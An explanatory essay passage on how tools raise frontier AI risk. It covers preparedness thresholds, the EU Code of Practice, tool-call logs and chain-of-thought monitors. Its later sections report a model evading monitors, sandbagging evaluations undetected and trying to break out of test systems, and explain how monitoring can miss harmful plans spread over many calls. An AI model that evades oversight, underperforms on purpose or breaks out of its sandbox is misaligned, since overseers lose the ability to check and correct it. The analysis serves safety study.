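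Their one estimate for an agent, on HotpotQA, shows how fragile these numbers can become. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, with roughly ten times the training compute. An agent harness called LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct. If every 15 points requires ten times the compute, the gain from LATS is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. The team calls this estimate very uncertain because it rests on two data points.

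No later measure seems to have replaced compute-equivalent gain, and the most serious challenge to it is still the one in the original paper. Developers now mostly test agents by attaching the tools and counting the tasks they complete. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best tools and harness available, and treating the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that precautions start before a model reaches the level that causes concern. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, which they cite, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold once it had passed half the tasks.

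### Thresholds for systems with tools

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking severe risks, rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create known biological or chemical threats. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, was the first product to which OpenAI gave this rating. The agent could use a command line, read a user's files through connections to services such as Google Drive, and act on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* describes the rating as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice create such threats.

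Better models probably helped push the system over the threshold, along with better tools, because the next month OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, a model rather than an agent product, the same rating for the same reason. OpenAI's statements don't separate the two effects. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including the small Luna, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that level, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The latter explains that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access", so the rating already assumes a harness.

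In one test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In another, which used 20 recently disclosed flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A model that could only write text might have proposed the same attacks, but it couldn't have tested and repaired them.

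OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The published V8 results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so they don't describe the product ordinary customers use. That product can still call tools; it differs mainly in which requests it refuses and in the classifiers that monitor it. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

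### What the EU Code asks of a provider

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also treats tools as part of the risk. According to the European Commission, the Code is voluntary and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the ability to use tools, including operating a computer, among the model capabilities that are possible sources of systemic risk. It lists access to tools separately, under "affordances", which depend on how and where someone deploys the model, so two copies of one model can have the same capability but very different access.

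A provider that signs the Code has to test the model with tools and a harness equivalent to those it expects in use. If it plans to sell the model with a browser and a command line, a test in a bare chat window isn't enough. It also has to consider any products it knows of that other companies have built on similar models. Its testing has to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in its risk scenarios could. When it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it has to leave a margin for capabilities the tests missed.

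Providers must continue to assess risk after a model's release. Each provider gives the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable, and may have to update it if access to additional tools materially undermines that explanation. Connecting the model to laboratory equipment might require an update, but adding a calendar is unlikely to. The provider makes the initial judgement, which gives it some room to decide that a new tool changes nothing important. If an update is required and the provider itself is adding the tool, it must finish the new assessment before customers can use the tool.

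The AI Act's own threshold is less sensitive to tools. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a model was trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations and then given a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 20. On the tasks where the tool helps, it would perform like a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but its training compute would remain well below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues raised this objection to regulating large training runs in general.

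The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Reading the log

Tools make a model more dangerous, but the harness's log of its tool calls also makes its behaviour easier to check. An overseer can see that some calls are wrong without knowing why the model made them. For example, an agent that was asked about late deliveries in Lyon shouldn't send the customer list to an outside address.

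A log helps only if somebody reads it in time. OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after it happened, and has since added more monitoring of its agents (Fortune, 2026). People can't read every call, since an agent may make hundreds in one task. Checking a random sample would miss most rare events, and a harmful plan may be spread over calls that look harmless one at a time. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a file called "debug" in its 40th call and upload that file in its 300th.

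Developers use other models to read logs of agents' tool calls and pass suspicious ones to people for review. When unauthorised calls are rare, even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms. Suppose agents make 10 million calls a day, 100 of them unauthorised, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 unauthorised calls and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Reviewing a day's flagged calls at one minute each would take about 168 hours.

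OpenAI runs such a monitor on all of its customers' tool-using work with Astra, which requires significant compute according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Classifiers check the model's reasoning as well as its actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may be able to review the action first, but in the API the task ends. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time.

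The monitor reads the reasoning because a log often doesn't show why an agent took an action. An agent that opens a settings file may be looking for the address of the test database or the administrator's password. If its chain of thought mentions the password, the monitor can stop the agent before its next call. This works only as long as the chain of thought reveals what the agent is about to do.

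### A chain of thought that reveals less

Researchers had warned that chain-of-thought monitoring might not last. A 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI also found some reassuring evidence with a test called CoT-Control. Reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, which would make it hard for them to hide a plan there.

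Astra is much better at this control than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 60.9% on OpenAI's measure compared with 16.1%, according to Forkast. Astra's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought. The decrease appears across most output lengths, according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

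OpenAI's overview adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Undetected underperformance also matters for capability thresholds, because the model's score will be too low even with the best tools attached.

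These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That inference is reasonable if long reasoning has to appear somewhere in the text, although well-hidden reasoning would be the hardest to find. Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that can do more computation internally before writing each token. If that is right, harder tasks might also leave less of their reasoning in the text, although OpenAI's overview doesn't give a cause for the decrease.

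OpenAI's main counterargument is that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That comparison is reliable only if the monitor detects misbehaviour equally well in both models. Suppose each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and a monitor that relied on the chain of thought flagged 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would then receive half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often.

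A test of actions avoids this problem. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and gave the models a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is better evidence that Astra's behaviour has improved, though a model that recognised the trap would also have avoided it. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. A provider that follows the EU Code has to report relevant changes of this kind to the AI Office, and the Code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example.

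### Withholding tools

A developer could also reduce the risk by leaving some tools out. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies restrict risky features and limit how often customers can use them. OpenAI began restricting network and tool access during Astra's development, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Missing tools are a weaker barrier for customers. Developers could write their own software to work around o1-preview's lack of function calling, but their requests still passed through OpenAI's servers. A company that hosts its own model can inspect requests, refuse them or close the account, even if it can't control what customers do with the model's answers.

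With an open-weight model, users don't need the developer's servers and can choose their own harness, as METR did for DeepSeek-R1. Once the weights are public, the developer can't take away tools or see how people use the model. This is a strong argument against relying on a lack of tools to keep an open-weight model safe.

Users can add tools that a model lacks, but this only weakly supports the claim that missing tools make no difference. Attaching a tool doesn't teach a model to use it, as the Qwen3 thinking models showed with Python. But users can also supply the missing training, as Cheng and colleagues did. In the examples that Davidson and colleagues collected, such training typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Reinforcement learning for today's agents may take a larger share, but leaving it out would probably delay a capable user rather than stop one.

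The developer of an open model therefore has to test it before release, with good tools and some training in their use, because it can't recall the weights if somebody later builds a better harness. For a closed model, restrictions are most useful while no open model can do the same work. Once one can, attackers can switch to it, and the restrictions mainly burden legitimate users. OpenAI already expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for people who defend computer systems.

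Whoever owns a scarce tool can control access to it. A laboratory can check who is sending instructions to its robot, and a bank can refuse a payment, regardless of which model wrote the request or whether that model's weights are public. Nobody can restrict access to a Python interpreter or a command line in this way, because anyone can download one.
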